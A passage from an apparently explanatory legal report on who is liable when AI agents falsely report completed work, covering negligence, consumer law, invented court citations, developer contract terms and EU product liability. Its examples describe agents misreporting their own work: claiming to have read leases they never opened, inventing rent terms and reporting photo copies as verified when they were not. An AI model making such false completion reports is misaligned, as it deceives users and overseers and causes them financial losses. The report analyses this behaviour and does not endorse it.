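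In December 2025, under Ferguson's leadership, the agency cancelled the order with Rytr's consent. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives three situations in which a supplier may be liable:

- It supplies deceptive marketing material that sellers then use on consumers.
- It supplies a product that is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the product to break section 5.

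The complaint did not show that Rytr fitted any of these descriptions. Rytr had not written deceptive marketing itself, and its service had legitimate uses, such as drafting an honest review. The complaint did not allege that anyone had published the reviews. The FTC adopted Ferguson's argument that the original theory would apply equally to the makers of pencils, printers and typewriters.

The developer of the tax agent would make the same argument, but its position is weaker. A Rytr subscriber who posted a fake review chose to deceive people, whereas the tax company wanted a true report and the agent itself introduced the falsehood. The agent is still not inherently deceptive, because it can check records properly. The most promising basis for liability is therefore what the developer knew. If its own tests showed that the agent often claimed to have read documents it had not opened, and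 it knew that tax companies passed these claims straight to customers, it had reason to know that those customers would receive false statements.

That argument fits the third situation, since a tax company can break section 5 without intending to. The tone of the Rytr order suggests the current FTC would be reluctant to bring such a case. It would be much more willing to bring one if the developer had itself advertised the agent as checking every document, because then the developer would have made the misleading statement.

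### Businesses that consumer law leaves out

The lease client is a company, so neither the UK Act nor the EU directive protects it. The woman in the tax example would also fall outside the UK Act if she were self-employed and had bought the service mainly for her business. Separate UK regulations prohibit misleading advertising aimed at businesses, but they give the victim no right to damages. They would also cover only the lease firm's advertising, not its review.

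The FTC does act for businesses, as DLA Piper notes in its account of the CMG case. But private parties cannot sue under the FTC Act, and the agency would be unlikely to spend resources on one company's property purchase.

Some American states also let businesses sue over deceptive practices. In Massachusetts, one business can sue another without proving intent, and if the conduct was wilful or knowing, the court must at least double the damages and may triple them. That could be valuable in variants A and B of the lease review. But courts there expect something worse than an ordinary breach of contract, which gives the firm a better argument in variant D. Texas protects many businesses with assets below $25 million but excludes most transactions above $500,000, so the firm would argue that the £5.0m purchase excludes the client.

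Australian law would help the lease client most. A firm that states invented lease terms as fact has misled its client under section 18, even if it carefully checked a sample. The client in variant D would therefore have a claim that it might not have under an English contract that requires reasonable care. A firm cannot contract out of section 18, although Australian courts have disagreed about whether it can cap the damages.

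Intent still affects what the client receives. A court can reduce the client's damages if the client was careless about its own interests, but not if the firm intended the loss or caused it by fraud. The client would claim the £400,000 it overpaid and might also claim some of the market fall. In *Kenny & Good v MGICA* (1999), the High Court of Australia made a careless valuer compensate a mortgage insurer for a loss that included a fall in the market. But that valuer had specifically recommended the property as security for a loan of three to five years. The lease firm gave no such assurance about the future, so the client could not count on recovering the other £500,000.

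## Professional negligence and careless statements

A business client that consumer law does not protect can still sue its adviser for negligence. It has to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty and a resulting loss, but not that anyone lied. In the lease review, the dispute would mostly be about how much of the agent's work a competent firm would have checked.

The firm owed a duty because it accepted £40,000 to review the leases for a buyer who would rely on the result. English clients can usually sue a professional in both contract and tort, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Henderson v Merrett* (1994). The damages tend to be the same, but the client can have longer to sue in negligence. A client that discovers the inventions eight years later has missed the six-year deadline in contract. In negligence, it normally has three years from when it should have discovered the problem,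 with a final deadline 15 years after the careless work.

### The competent-peer standard

English law judges professionals by the standards of their peers. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy given without a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether to use one. The judge told the jury that a doctor was not negligent if he had followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepted as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) confirms that this test still applies to clinicians who use AI.

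The firm in variant D would therefore have a strong defence if a respectable group of property lawyers would also have stopped after comparing 20 leases. The firm in variant C would need evidence that competent lawyers send out an agent's work without checking any of it, and few experts would be willing to testify to that.

Following common practice is not always a defence to negligence. In *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), solicitors in Hong Kong handed over a lender's money in return for another solicitor's promise to send the title documents, and the other solicitor ran off with the money. Almost every firm in Hong Kong worked this way, but the Privy Council still held the lender's solicitors negligent because the risk was obvious and easy to avoid. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a profession that habitually trusted its AI agents.

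There may not yet be a settled professional practice for using AI against which courts can compare a professional's conduct. Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI* reports that the UKJT expects courts to look at what competent professionals do, as described by expert witnesses, and at "professional bodies' regulations and/or guidance". Mishcon de Reya predicts that guidance from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors will frame how courts assess surveyors. The Institution's standard on AI, in force since March 2026, requires surveyors to record in writing their decisions about whether AI output is reliable. A surveyor without such a record will find it harder to show that anyone considered whether the output was reliable.

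Other professions have also begun to issue guidance on AI. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, published guidance on AI in audits in June 2025. It also reviewed six large audit firms and found that they did not formally measure how automated tools affected the quality of their work. In the United States, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered the case of an engineer who had given AI-generated design documents only a cursory review, and concluded that he had not kept proper control of the work. A judge can use guidance like this as a starting point for deciding whether a professional was negligent, but following or ignoring it does not settle the question.

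### Ways to be negligent with AI

The UKJT lists several ways professionals may fail to take reasonable care with AI. The left column of this table combines the accounts from Mandagere and Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, and the right column applies them to the lease review.

| Failing | Example in the lease review |
|---|---|
| Choosing an unsuitable system or not investigating its supplier | The firm buys an agent that cannot read scanned documents |
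| Not understanding the system | The partner assumes that a green tick beside a lease means the agent has opened it |
| Not testing the system for the task | The firm tries the agent on 10 leases, then gives it 200 |
| Not telling the client about the AI | The client thinks that lawyers are reading the leases |
| Putting confidential material into an insecure system | A trainee pastes tenants' details into a public chatbot |
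| Not overseeing the output | The firm sends out the review without checking for inventions |

The lease client could not rely on some of these failings, because they did not cause its loss. A firm that leaks tenants' details breaches its duty, but the leak would not have made the property look more valuable. Telling the client that the firm used AI is not a complete defence. Mandagere notes that a lawyer who does so must still use the system with reasonable care.

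The UKJT also thinks professionals can be negligent for *not* using AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* gives the UKJT's three examples: a radiologist who does not use an affordable system that is extremely good at finding tumours, an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud among a very large number of similar transactions, and a solicitor who does not tell a client that AI could help to review a large volume of documents.

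A&O Shearman questions whether courts should second-guess a professional who chooses one suitable tool over another, and suggests that liability is likely only where the choice could make a major difference. The UKJT's view has an American precedent in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where two tugs lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have heard about with a radio. Few tug owners had fitted radios, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

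The auditor example also limits how much checking the law can require. The UKJT chose a business with so many transactions that people could not realistically review each one. If an auditor must use AI there, they can't also have a duty to check every result by hand, so in some jobs checking a sample has to be enough.

### How much checking is enough

The American Bar Association addressed a situation very close to the lease review in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. Under the opinion, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts does not necessarily have to read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. *AI legal malpractice* reports sharp criticism of the opinion for allowing "less independent verification or review" of familiar tools.

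An agent that reads every page of 10 contracts may still skip files when it gets 200. In OverclaimBench, false claims of coverage were common in the long reviews. A test on a small set shows whether the agent can summarise a lease, but it is poor evidence that the agent will open every file in a large set, so the firm needs to check the job it is delivering.

How large a sample it needs depends on how many leases are false. The firm in variant D had about a 59% chance of missing all five, because each false lease in turn had to take one of the remaining places outside the sample of 20:

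(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) × (176/196) ≈ 0.59.

The same method, with 70 fractions instead of five for variant C, gives the other figures in this table.

| Leases compared at random | Chance of missing every false lease if 70 are false | If 5 are false |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.6% | 83.5% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 58.7% |
| 50 | practically zero | 23.3% |
| 90 | practically zero | 4.8% |

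In variant C, a lawyer who spent perhaps a morning comparing seven leases would have had a 95% chance of exposing the falsification. Skipping that check would be very hard to defend. In variant D, the firm found nothing false in its sample of 20 leases, but a sample that size would miss every false lease about 5% of the time even if there were 26 of them. The firm could reasonably conclude that the agent had not invented terms on a large scale, but not that the review was free of inventions.

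These figures hold only for a random sample. If the agent worked through the leases in order and stopped at number 130, a lawyer who compares the first 20 will find nothing wrong.

If the software logs every file the agent opens, the firm can also compare that log with the list of leases in a few minutes. In variant C this would reveal all 70 unopened leases at once. It would also reveal the five in variant D if the agent never opened them, so the client's best argument there may be that the firm ignored its log, not that it sampled too few leases. The comparison would not reveal a rent that the agent invented after opening the lease, so a careful firm would also sample the leases.

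### Weighing the cost of a check against the risk

Learned Hand also gave American law its best-known formula for carelessness. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the employee who should have been aboard was away. Hand said that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss it would cause (L), and the burden of preventing it (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

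B < P × L.

For the lease review, assume that comparing one lease with its summary takes half an hour and costs £50. A falsified review would cost the client £400,000, and the firm would reread everything if it found one invented term. The firm then has to estimate the chance that the agent has invented terms for five leases. The table shows what each extra batch of checks is worth if that chance is 5% or 1%, ignoring the cost of any rereading.

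| Extra leases compared | Extra cost | Expected loss avoided if the risk is 5% | If the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 | £1,000 | £8,260 | £1,650 |
| Next 30 | £1,500 | £7,080 | £1,420 |
| Next 40 | £2,000 | £3,700 | £740 |
| Last 110 | £5,500 | £970 | £190 |

If the risk is 5%, the firm should go on to compare 90 leases, so stopping at 20 was careless. If it is 1%, comparing the next 30 would cost slightly more than it saves, and the firm in variant D did enough. Comparing all 200 is not worth the money in either case. Whether the firm was careless therefore depends on how often this agent falsifies reviews like this one, and a firm that never tested its agent has no evidence for the lower figure.

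The formula also shows why a liability cap can lead to too little checking. The duty depends on the client's possible loss of £400,000, but a firm with a £200,000 cap can lose only half that. At a 5% risk, checking another 40 leases after the first 50 costs £2,000 and saves the client £3,700, but it saves the firm only £1,850, so a firm that considered only its own costs would stop at 50.

English courts weigh the factors in this table without using an equation, and they would probably give more weight to evidence of what competent lawyers do. The calculation is most useful for testing the evidence of an expert who says that a sample of 20 is normal. If it shows that the normal practice is plainly inadequate for a £5.0m purchase, the client can invoke *Edward Wong*.

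### What judges expect: the invented-citation cases

Judges have discussed unchecked AI work mostly when lawyers have cited cases that do not exist. The leading English decision is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two sets of lawyers. In one case, a trainee barrister cited five invented cases in a claim for emergency housing. She denied using AI to research them but could not explain where they came from.

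In the other case, a businessman claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank had done legal research with public AI tools, and his solicitor submitted it to the court without checking it. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One of the invented cases bore the name of the judge deciding the application.

The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as official databases of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. The duty also covers relying on research that someone else did with AI, just as a lawyer is responsible for relying on a trainee's work. A tax tribunal had suggested asking the tool not to answer when it was unsure, but the High Court said this did not materially reduce the risk and the critical safeguard was to check the output.

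Hughes-Williams and Brain (2026), in *Legal statement on liability for AI harms*, report the UKJT's view that a barrister who leaves invented authorities in a document has breached the duty of care and may be in contempt of court. They also quote Vos's advice that lawyers should be able to show "by a clear audit trail" that they checked.

These decisions are strong evidence against the firm in variant C, which checked nothing, but weaker evidence against the firm in variant D. *Ayinde* requires lawyers to check their citations, and a lawyer can look up 45 in an afternoon. Comparing 200 leases at half an hour each would take 100 hours. A court would also expect more care with documents that judges rely on than with a commercial review at an agreed price.

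An American case from August 2026 shows how a lawyer can fail to check AI output because she misunderstands the tool. LAist's *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026) reports that lawyers for a former homeowner found fake citations in the insurer's court filings. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* puts the total at seven fake citations across eight filings. The lawyer said she had believed that the AI platform was connected to her firm's legal database and checked citations itself, but neither was true. Her mistake is an example of the UKJT's "lack of understanding", and a five-minute test with one invented case name would probably have corrected it.

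Careless use of AI can also undermine an expert's independence. In September 2026, CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* described a Texas lawsuit by victims of a factory explosion. The plaintiffs said that an expert for the manufacturer 3M had used ChatGPT to write more than 80% of his report. One of his prompts began "Show how 3M is 0% at fault". An expert should draw conclusions from the evidence, but this prompt dictated one in advance, and checking every sentence of the answer would not correct that. In England, a client whose case collapses because of such a report could sue its own expert for negligence, since the Supreme Court removed experts' immunity in *Jones v Kaney* (2011).

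### Why a sanction is not a damages award

Damages for negligence compensate a client for a loss, but sanctions for misleading a court protect the justice system, so a judge can sanction a lawyer whose client lost nothing. In the housing case in *Ayinde*, the council had already given the claimant accommodation by the time of the costs hearing. The barrister and the law centre that instructed her still had to pay £2,000 each to the council, which had wasted time looking for cases that did not exist.

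In two American cases, the sanctions followed the same pattern and gave the client no money. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes how a New York lawyer had to pay the lawyers who exposed his false citations. In Maine, a judge ordered a lawyer to take a course and set up "clear procedures" at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026).

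A sanction can even leave the client worse off. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a case in which the judge struck out a defendant's filings and entered judgment against them because of their lawyer's conduct. The lawyer also had to pay the other side's fees.

That client could sue its lawyer, but it would have to prove what the lost case was worth. In England, if it had a 40% chance of winning £100,000, it could recover about £40,000 for the lost chance. In most American states, it would get nothing, because it would have to prove that it would probably have won. If the case was hopeless, the client lost little, however badly the lawyer behaved.

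A firm's liability for negligence also differs from its exposure to court sanctions. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed quotations that did not exist. When somebody pointed this out, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions in place. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 personally but did not sanction the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. In a negligence claim by the client, the policy would not protect the firm, because it is vicariously liable for a lawyer's carelessness however well it is managed.

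Remedies also differ in the state of mind they require. Contempt of court requires a lawyer to know that the material is false or to lack an honest belief that it is true, much like deceit. In *Ayinde*, the High Court decided that the solicitor in the bank case had not met that test because he did not realise the citations were fake, but it still referred him to his regulator for failing to check them.

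Published decisions about invented work mostly concern sanctions and discipline, so they offer little guidance on how courts would measure a client's loss. One Ohio case involved both discipline and client losses. The state's Supreme Court suspended a lawyer indefinitely in November 2026, and Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she had been dishonest about citing four invented cases and owed more than $647,000 in judgments for neglecting clients' matters, incompetent work and false statements to courts. However, the report does not attribute the clients' losses to AI.

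Clients' claims may leave few published decisions because professionals' insurers usually settle good claims in private. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* suggests that claims over a chatbot's careless statements may also be impractical to litigate. Someone who loses £300 after a chatbot's wrong answer, for example, would spend far more than that on a lawyer.

### Careless statements to people outside the contract

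Suppose the client also showed the firm's review to a bank, which relied on the invented rents when it lent the client £3.5m and later lost money. Unlike the client, the bank has no contract with the firm. Courts are cautious about claims like the bank's because one careless statement can reach far more people than a defective product can, and might cause losses to thousands of them.

In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the House of Lords held that a person who takes responsibility for a statement, knowing that somebody else will reasonably rely on it, can owe that other person a duty of care. English lawyers had long assumed, following *Derry v Peek*, that a careless but honest statement created no liability outside a contract or a few special relationships. An advertising agency wanted to know whether a customer could pay its bills, so the agency's bank asked the customer's bank, which gave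 a favourable reference. The customer failed and the agency lost about £17,000. The agency's claim was unsuccessful because the customer's bank had given the reference "without responsibility".

Under this rule, the lender in the example has a good claim if the firm knew the client would show the review to a bank considering this loan, but a weak one if the firm thought the review was for the client alone. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that auditors owed no duty to a company that had relied on their published audit in a takeover, because the audit was not for that purpose.

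The bank's reliance must also be reasonable. In *Steel v NRAM* (2018), a borrower's solicitor wrongly told a lender that the borrower was repaying its whole loan. The lender gave up its security without checking its own file. The Supreme Court held that the solicitor owed the lender no duty, because a commercial lender could not reasonably rely on the other side's solicitor for something it could easily check itself. A bank that already held copies of the leases could face the same difficulty.

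American courts often use section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which applies to people who, in the course of their business, carelessly supply false information for others to use in a transaction. They are liable only to the person or limited group they intend to guide, or know that the recipient intends to guide, and only for losses from the transaction they had in mind or one much like it. For example, a firm that writes a review for a client need not know which bank will read it, as long as the firm knows that the client will show it to lenders.

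New York is stricter because of *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). Accountants certified a rubber importer's books after one of its employees had added more than $700,000 of fictitious sales. The accountants supplied 32 signed copies of the balance sheet, knowing that the importer would show it to lenders. One lender relied on it and lost its money. Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected the lender's negligence claim because he feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

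Cardozo did let the lender pursue a fraud claim, because the accountants had certified that the balance sheet agreed with the books, and a jury could find that they did not really know this or had closed their eyes to the obvious. New York has since relaxed the negligence rule slightly, but an accounting firm can still be liable for negligence only if it did something to show that it understood a particular lender was relying on it, such as sending that lender a copy of its report.

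Cardozo's fear of indeterminate liability applies to AI agents because an agent can send the same invented rent figure to 50,000 readers of a property website for almost nothing. A court is unlikely to hold the website's owner liable for every investment that follows. But the rule should not protect a deployer whose agent reports to one named bank about one loan, because both the reader and the purpose are known.

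A&O Shearman warns that, in the UKJT's view, a deployer may be making implied statements about how it developed and tested its tool even if it labels the output as unreviewed AI work. For example, if a firm tells a bank that "our AI prepared this summary" but has never tested the AI on leases, the bank could argue that the firm implied it had.

### Whether a check would have found the inventions

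A client must show that it would have avoided the loss if the firm had taken care. This is easy to show in variant C, because almost any reasonable check would have exposed the fabrications. In variant D, the result can depend on a difference of a few leases.

Suppose the court decides that a competent firm would have compared 30 leases. The firm compared 20 and found nothing wrong. Another 10 would have had only about a 25% chance of including one of the five false leases, so the client has not proved that the missing checks would probably have helped, and it recovers nothing. If the court instead requires 44 leases or more, the client proves its case on the balance of probabilities and recovers in full. At 50 leases, for example, the extra 30 would have had about a 60% chance of including a false one, and the court does not reduce the damages by 40% to reflect the chance that they would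 have missed all five.

The client must then show what it would have done if it had known the truth. If it would probably have paid less or refused the deal, it has proved its loss. Where the outcome depends on what someone else would have done, English courts base damages on the value of the lost chance. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), a buyer whose solicitors had not warned it about a risk could recover for the lost chance of negotiating better terms with the seller.

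Missing records make all of this harder, but the firm will not necessarily benefit. Mandagere explains that English courts may judge a claimant's evidence benevolently if the defendant's breach of duty made the claim hard to prove. If the firm should have kept the agent's log and did not, a judge could accept the client's account of which leases the agent skipped. The client could also try to fill the gap by experiment. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the UKJT expects experts to review the prompts and run different scenarios to find out how an AI produced its output. If the agent skipped 60 to 80 leases every time it repeated the job, that would be persuasive evidence.

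The firm should fail if it argues that the agent acted on its own and so broke the link between the firm's carelessness and the loss. Slaughter and May notes that developers and deployers can be liable for harm that AI causes autonomously unless the harm was unforeseeable, and an invented lease term is the sort of error that a check is meant to catch.

### The risk the adviser took on

An adviser may not be responsible for a loss even if it would not have happened without the careless advice. In the *South Australia* case mentioned earlier, Lord Hoffmann imagined a doctor who carelessly tells a mountaineer that his knee is fit. The mountaineer goes on an expedition he would otherwise have avoided, and suffers an injury that has nothing to do with his knee. The doctor is not liable, because he was responsible only for protecting the mountaineer from the risks of a bad knee, not from the other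 risks of mountaineering.

In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021), the Supreme Court restated the rule by asking what risk the adviser's duty was meant to guard against. Accountants had wrongly told a building society that it could use an accounting method that smoothed out the changing value of its interest-rate contracts. Relying on this advice, the society bought many long-term contracts, which it had to close at a loss of more than £32 million when the mistake came to light. Although falling interest rates had caused much of the loss, the Court held that it was within the scope of the accountants' duty because the society had wanted to know whether it could safely hold such contracts.

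The firm's liability therefore depends on what the lease client asked for. If the client asked only about the terms of the leases, it bears the loss from the fall in the market. If it asked whether buying the property was a sensible investment, and the firm agreed to advise on that, the firm could be responsible for that loss as well. More than half of the client's £900,000 loss can depend on the purpose stated in the engagement letter.

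### The client's own carelessness

The building society in the *Manchester* case recovered only half its damages because it had carelessly taken on far too many long-term contracts. A&O Shearman reports that the UKJT expects such reductions mainly in commercial cases, for example where a user ignores warnings supplied with an AI system or fails to act when errors first appear. Mills & Reeve says private individuals are less likely to have their damages reduced.

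The lease client did nothing wrong by trusting the review, since it paid the firm to read the leases. Its position would be weaker if the review gave one shop twice the rent of the identical shop next door and the client didn't ask why. If the court put the client's share of the blame at 25%, its damages would fall from £400,000 to £300,000. But the cap would normally apply after that reduction, so the firm would still owe £200,000. The reduction would save the firm money only if the client's share of the blame exceeded half.

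Most American states also reduce damages in proportion to fault, though many bar a claimant who was mostly to blame, and a few bar anyone who was careless at all. In England, a court can reduce damages for breach of contract if the firm promised only to take care, because that duty matches its duty in negligence. If the firm broke a strict promise to read all 200 leases, the client's carelessness does not reduce the damages, under *Barclays Bank v Fairclough Building* (1995).

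## Claims against developers and how the loss is divided

Even if the client in variant C sues the firm successfully, the liability cap leaves it £200,000 short of what it overpaid. It may try to recover the rest from the developer, which built the agent that invented the lease terms and often has far more money than the firm. But the client has no contract with the developer, and most other claims fail because the client lost only money. The firm has a contract with the developer, though developers write their contracts so that they owe very little for false output.

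### What developers promise business customers

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the May 2025 services agreement from OpenAI are similar on the points that matter most here.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No promise that output will be accurate | No promise that output will be accurate, complete or error-free |
| Checking | The customer alone must evaluate accuracy | The customer must decide where human review is needed, and must warn its own users to check factual claims |
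| Performance | The service will match its documentation in all material respects | No comparable promise |
| Third-party claims the developer will pay for | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Cap on damages | Fees from the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Fees from the previous 12 months, with no such exception |

OpenAI's January 2026 business terms keep the 12-month cap and still exclude indirect losses, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. ConductAtlas also records a limit based on 12 months' fees for Google's cloud services. Google Cloud says its indemnity (a promise to cover someone else's loss) for generated output covers intellectual property claims. These indemnities therefore give a customer some protection if an agent copies a stranger's paragraph into a lease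 review, but none if the agent makes up the rent figure.

Suppose the lease firm paid its developer £12,000 over the year before the review. The firm could recover at most that amount, and might get nothing. To recover anything, it has to find a promise that the developer broke. Under OpenAI's terms, it could rely on the documentation if, for example, this said that the agent flags every file it fails to open. Under Anthropic's terms, it would have a much weaker basis for a claim. Either developer could also argue that the firm's payment to its client is an indirect loss, which both contracts exclude.

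A British firm may also find it harder to challenge the developer's liability cap than its client would find it to challenge the firm's. The client can ask an English court whether the firm's cap is reasonable. But Anthropic's terms require disputes with UK customers to go to arbitration in Dublin under Irish law, so the English test of reasonableness would probably not apply.

OpenAI's terms add a risk for the firm, which, as the customer, must indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the firm's content, including output. The cap does not limit this indemnity. If the client somehow won £400,000 from OpenAI, OpenAI could ask the firm to reimburse it, even though the firm had limited its liability to the client to £200,000. The firm would reply that the clause does not clearly cover OpenAI's own carelessness, and English courts read such clauses narrowly. Anthropic's customers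 give a narrower indemnity, which covers their inputs and prohibited uses of the service.

Many firms will instead rent a specialised lease-review product built on another company's model. A&O Shearman calls the makers of such products the "squeezed middle", because customers may hold them liable for losses they cannot recover from the model's developer. A product maker that spends £2m a year on a model has a high liability cap to claim under, but the cap is of little use if the developer never promised accuracy.

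### The rule against recovering pure economic loss

The client's other option is to sue the developer in negligence. The developer's liability cap would not bind the client, which never agreed to it. This claim is difficult because English law imposes no general duty to avoid carelessly causing others purely financial loss.

*Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) is the standard illustration. Contractors cut the power cable to a factory that was melting metal. The factory's owner recovered £368 for the metal that spoiled and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal, because both losses came from physical damage. It could not recover the £1,767 profit on four more melts that the power cut prevented.

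Judges defend the rule partly because they fear indeterminate liability, as Cardozo did in *Ultramares*, and partly because businesses can often protect themselves through contracts. The lease client could have asked the firm for a higher cap, whereas a pedestrian has no chance to negotiate with a careless driver.

The rule also applies to manufacturers. In *Muirhead v Industrial Tank Specialities* (1986), a fish merchant bought a tank system to keep lobsters alive until Christmas, when prices were high. The pumps had French motors that did not suit the British electricity supply, and the lobsters died when the motors cut out. The installer was insolvent, so the merchant sued the manufacturer of the motors. The Court of Appeal allowed him to recover for the dead lobsters and the lost profit on them, but not for his other financial losses from the system's failure. The lease client is in a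 similar position, except that none of its property was damaged.

The main exception is for a defendant who has assumed responsibility towards the claimant, as in *Hedley Byrne*. A developer that has never heard of the client has seldom done this. In *Henderson v Merrett*, Lord Goff explained that a building subcontractor does not normally assume responsibility towards the building's owner, because the parties have chosen to set out their duties in a chain of contracts. The client, firm and developer are in a similar chain. The client's best authority is *Junior Books v Veitchi* (1982), in which the House of Lords allowed a factory owner to sue a flooring subcontractor directly for a defective floor. Later courts have treated that case as limited to its unusual facts.

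American law starts from much the same rule. California makes an exception if the defendant's work was meant to affect the plaintiff. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant recovered from a contractor whose slow work for its landlord had cost it customers. But in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court refused to extend the exception to local businesses that lost trade after a huge gas leak. A developer that customised the agent for this property purchase would be closer to the contractor in *J'Aire*, while one that sells the same agent to thousands of firms can rely on the gas leak decision.

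The firm could try to recover part of its payment through the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*, report the taskforce's example of a hospital trust that pays a patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic tool and then seeks a contribution from its developer. The trust can get a contribution only if the developer is also liable for the patient's harm. The lease developer probably owes the client nothing, so the firm probably has no right to a contribution. Even if it did, its contract with the developer could limit the amount.

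### General-purpose models and narrow applications

According to Whittaker, the UKJT thinks the developer of an application built for a narrow purpose is likely to be liable for carelessness, but the developer of a general-purpose model usually will not be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that it may be hard to show that its developer should have foreseen a particular one.

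The taskforce gives the example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans. According to A&O Shearman, the tool's developer may owe a duty if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, that radiologists would struggle to detect them, and that they would cause harm. The developer of a specialised lease-review agent arguably meets all three conditions, since an invented rent looks just like a real one. But the lease client would still have to overcome the rule on pure economic loss because, unlike the radiologist's patient, the client suffers no physical injury.

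A developer's argument that the harm was unforeseeable is less convincing for false completion claims than for most other failures. The developer may never have thought about leases, but it has good reason to know that its model sometimes claims to have read files it never opened, whatever they contain. A court could therefore find the harm foreseeable even if the developer did not foresee this use. It would probably still dismiss the client's suit, because a duty to everyone who loses money through a false completion claim would be almost unlimited.

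A developer may take on more responsibility by issuing updates. The UKJT thinks a developer that has issued updates to reduce a risk is more likely to owe a duty to keep doing so. A&O Shearman notes that this could discourage helpful updates, but expects developers to worry more about claims over known faults they left unfixed. Suppose the developer of the lease product tells firms in March that it has fixed a bug that made the agent skip scanned files. A firm that relied on this in May would have a better argument that the developer took responsibility for the problem, although the firm would still have to deal with the contract.

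The UKJT also considers the liability of developers that create a "source of danger", for instance by releasing a system without safeguards when they know its misuse can cause certain kinds of harm. It expects such liability to be rare, and compares a model's developer to a knife manufacturer. A&O Shearman doubts this comparison, because misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread damage than misuse of a knife. Neither argument fits the lease review well, because both concern misuse and the firm used the agent for the job the developer sold it to do.

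Causation is easier to prove. The lease client would have avoided the loss if the agent had reported honestly or if the firm had checked, so both failures were necessary causes. Mishcon de Reya describes the taskforce's discussion of a different kind of case, in which several careless parties contribute to a harm but no single contribution was necessary for it. The lease client does not need the rule for those cases.

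### Strict product liability

The main EU law on strict product liability is Directive 2024/2853, *Liability for defective products* (2024). It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary of the same title. Products on sale before then remain under the 1985 directive.

The new directive treats software as a product, even if customers only use it online, and treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. A business that puts its own name on somebody else's agent counts as a manufacturer too. But the list of losses that the directive covers is short:

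- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner did not use for professional purposes.

The directive protects only human beings, and pure economic loss alone does not give them a claim. The lease client's claim would fail on both grounds, because the client is a company and its loss was purely economic. The woman whose tax agent ignored her records would also have no claim, because her £60 fee and £90 penalty were purely financial losses.

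The directive could still help some people harmed when an agent falsely reports that it has finished a task. For example, a man might ask an agent to copy 20 years of family photographs to a new drive and then erase the old one. If the agent copies only half of them, reports that it has verified every file, and erases the old drive, he could claim the cost of recovering the lost photographs, unless he could restore them for free from a backup. A wedding photographer who lost clients' pictures the same way could not claim, because the data was for professional use.

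A covered claimant has several advantages that the lease client lacks:

- **Evidence.** Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. If the workings of the AI make proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect was likely.
- **Warnings.** A developer cannot make a defective product safe just by listing everything that might go wrong.
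- **Contracts.** The developer cannot limit its liability to the injured person by contract, so a 12-month cap would have no effect.
- **Other people's mistakes.** A third party's failure to check the agent's work does not reduce what the developer owes, though the claimant's own carelessness can.

The developer has a defence if no one could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge available. That defence would be hard to argue when an agent falsely reports that it has finished a task, since researchers and developers have published measurements of this behaviour.

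The directive also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, so a developer might argue that a false report is only information. That argument is weak in the photograph example, where the program itself erased the files, but stronger if a person acts on what an agent wrote. American courts have drawn a similar line. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida judge let product liability claims over a teenager's death proceed if they concerned a chatbot app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

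Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 is narrower. A&O Shearman and Whittaker both report the UKJT's view that the Act generally covers AI only as part of a physical product, such as a robot or a self-driving car.

| | EU directive of 2024 | UK Act of 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Software sold on its own | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Injury from a physical product containing AI | Covered | Covered |
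| Loss of personal data | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Pure economic loss | Not covered | Not covered |

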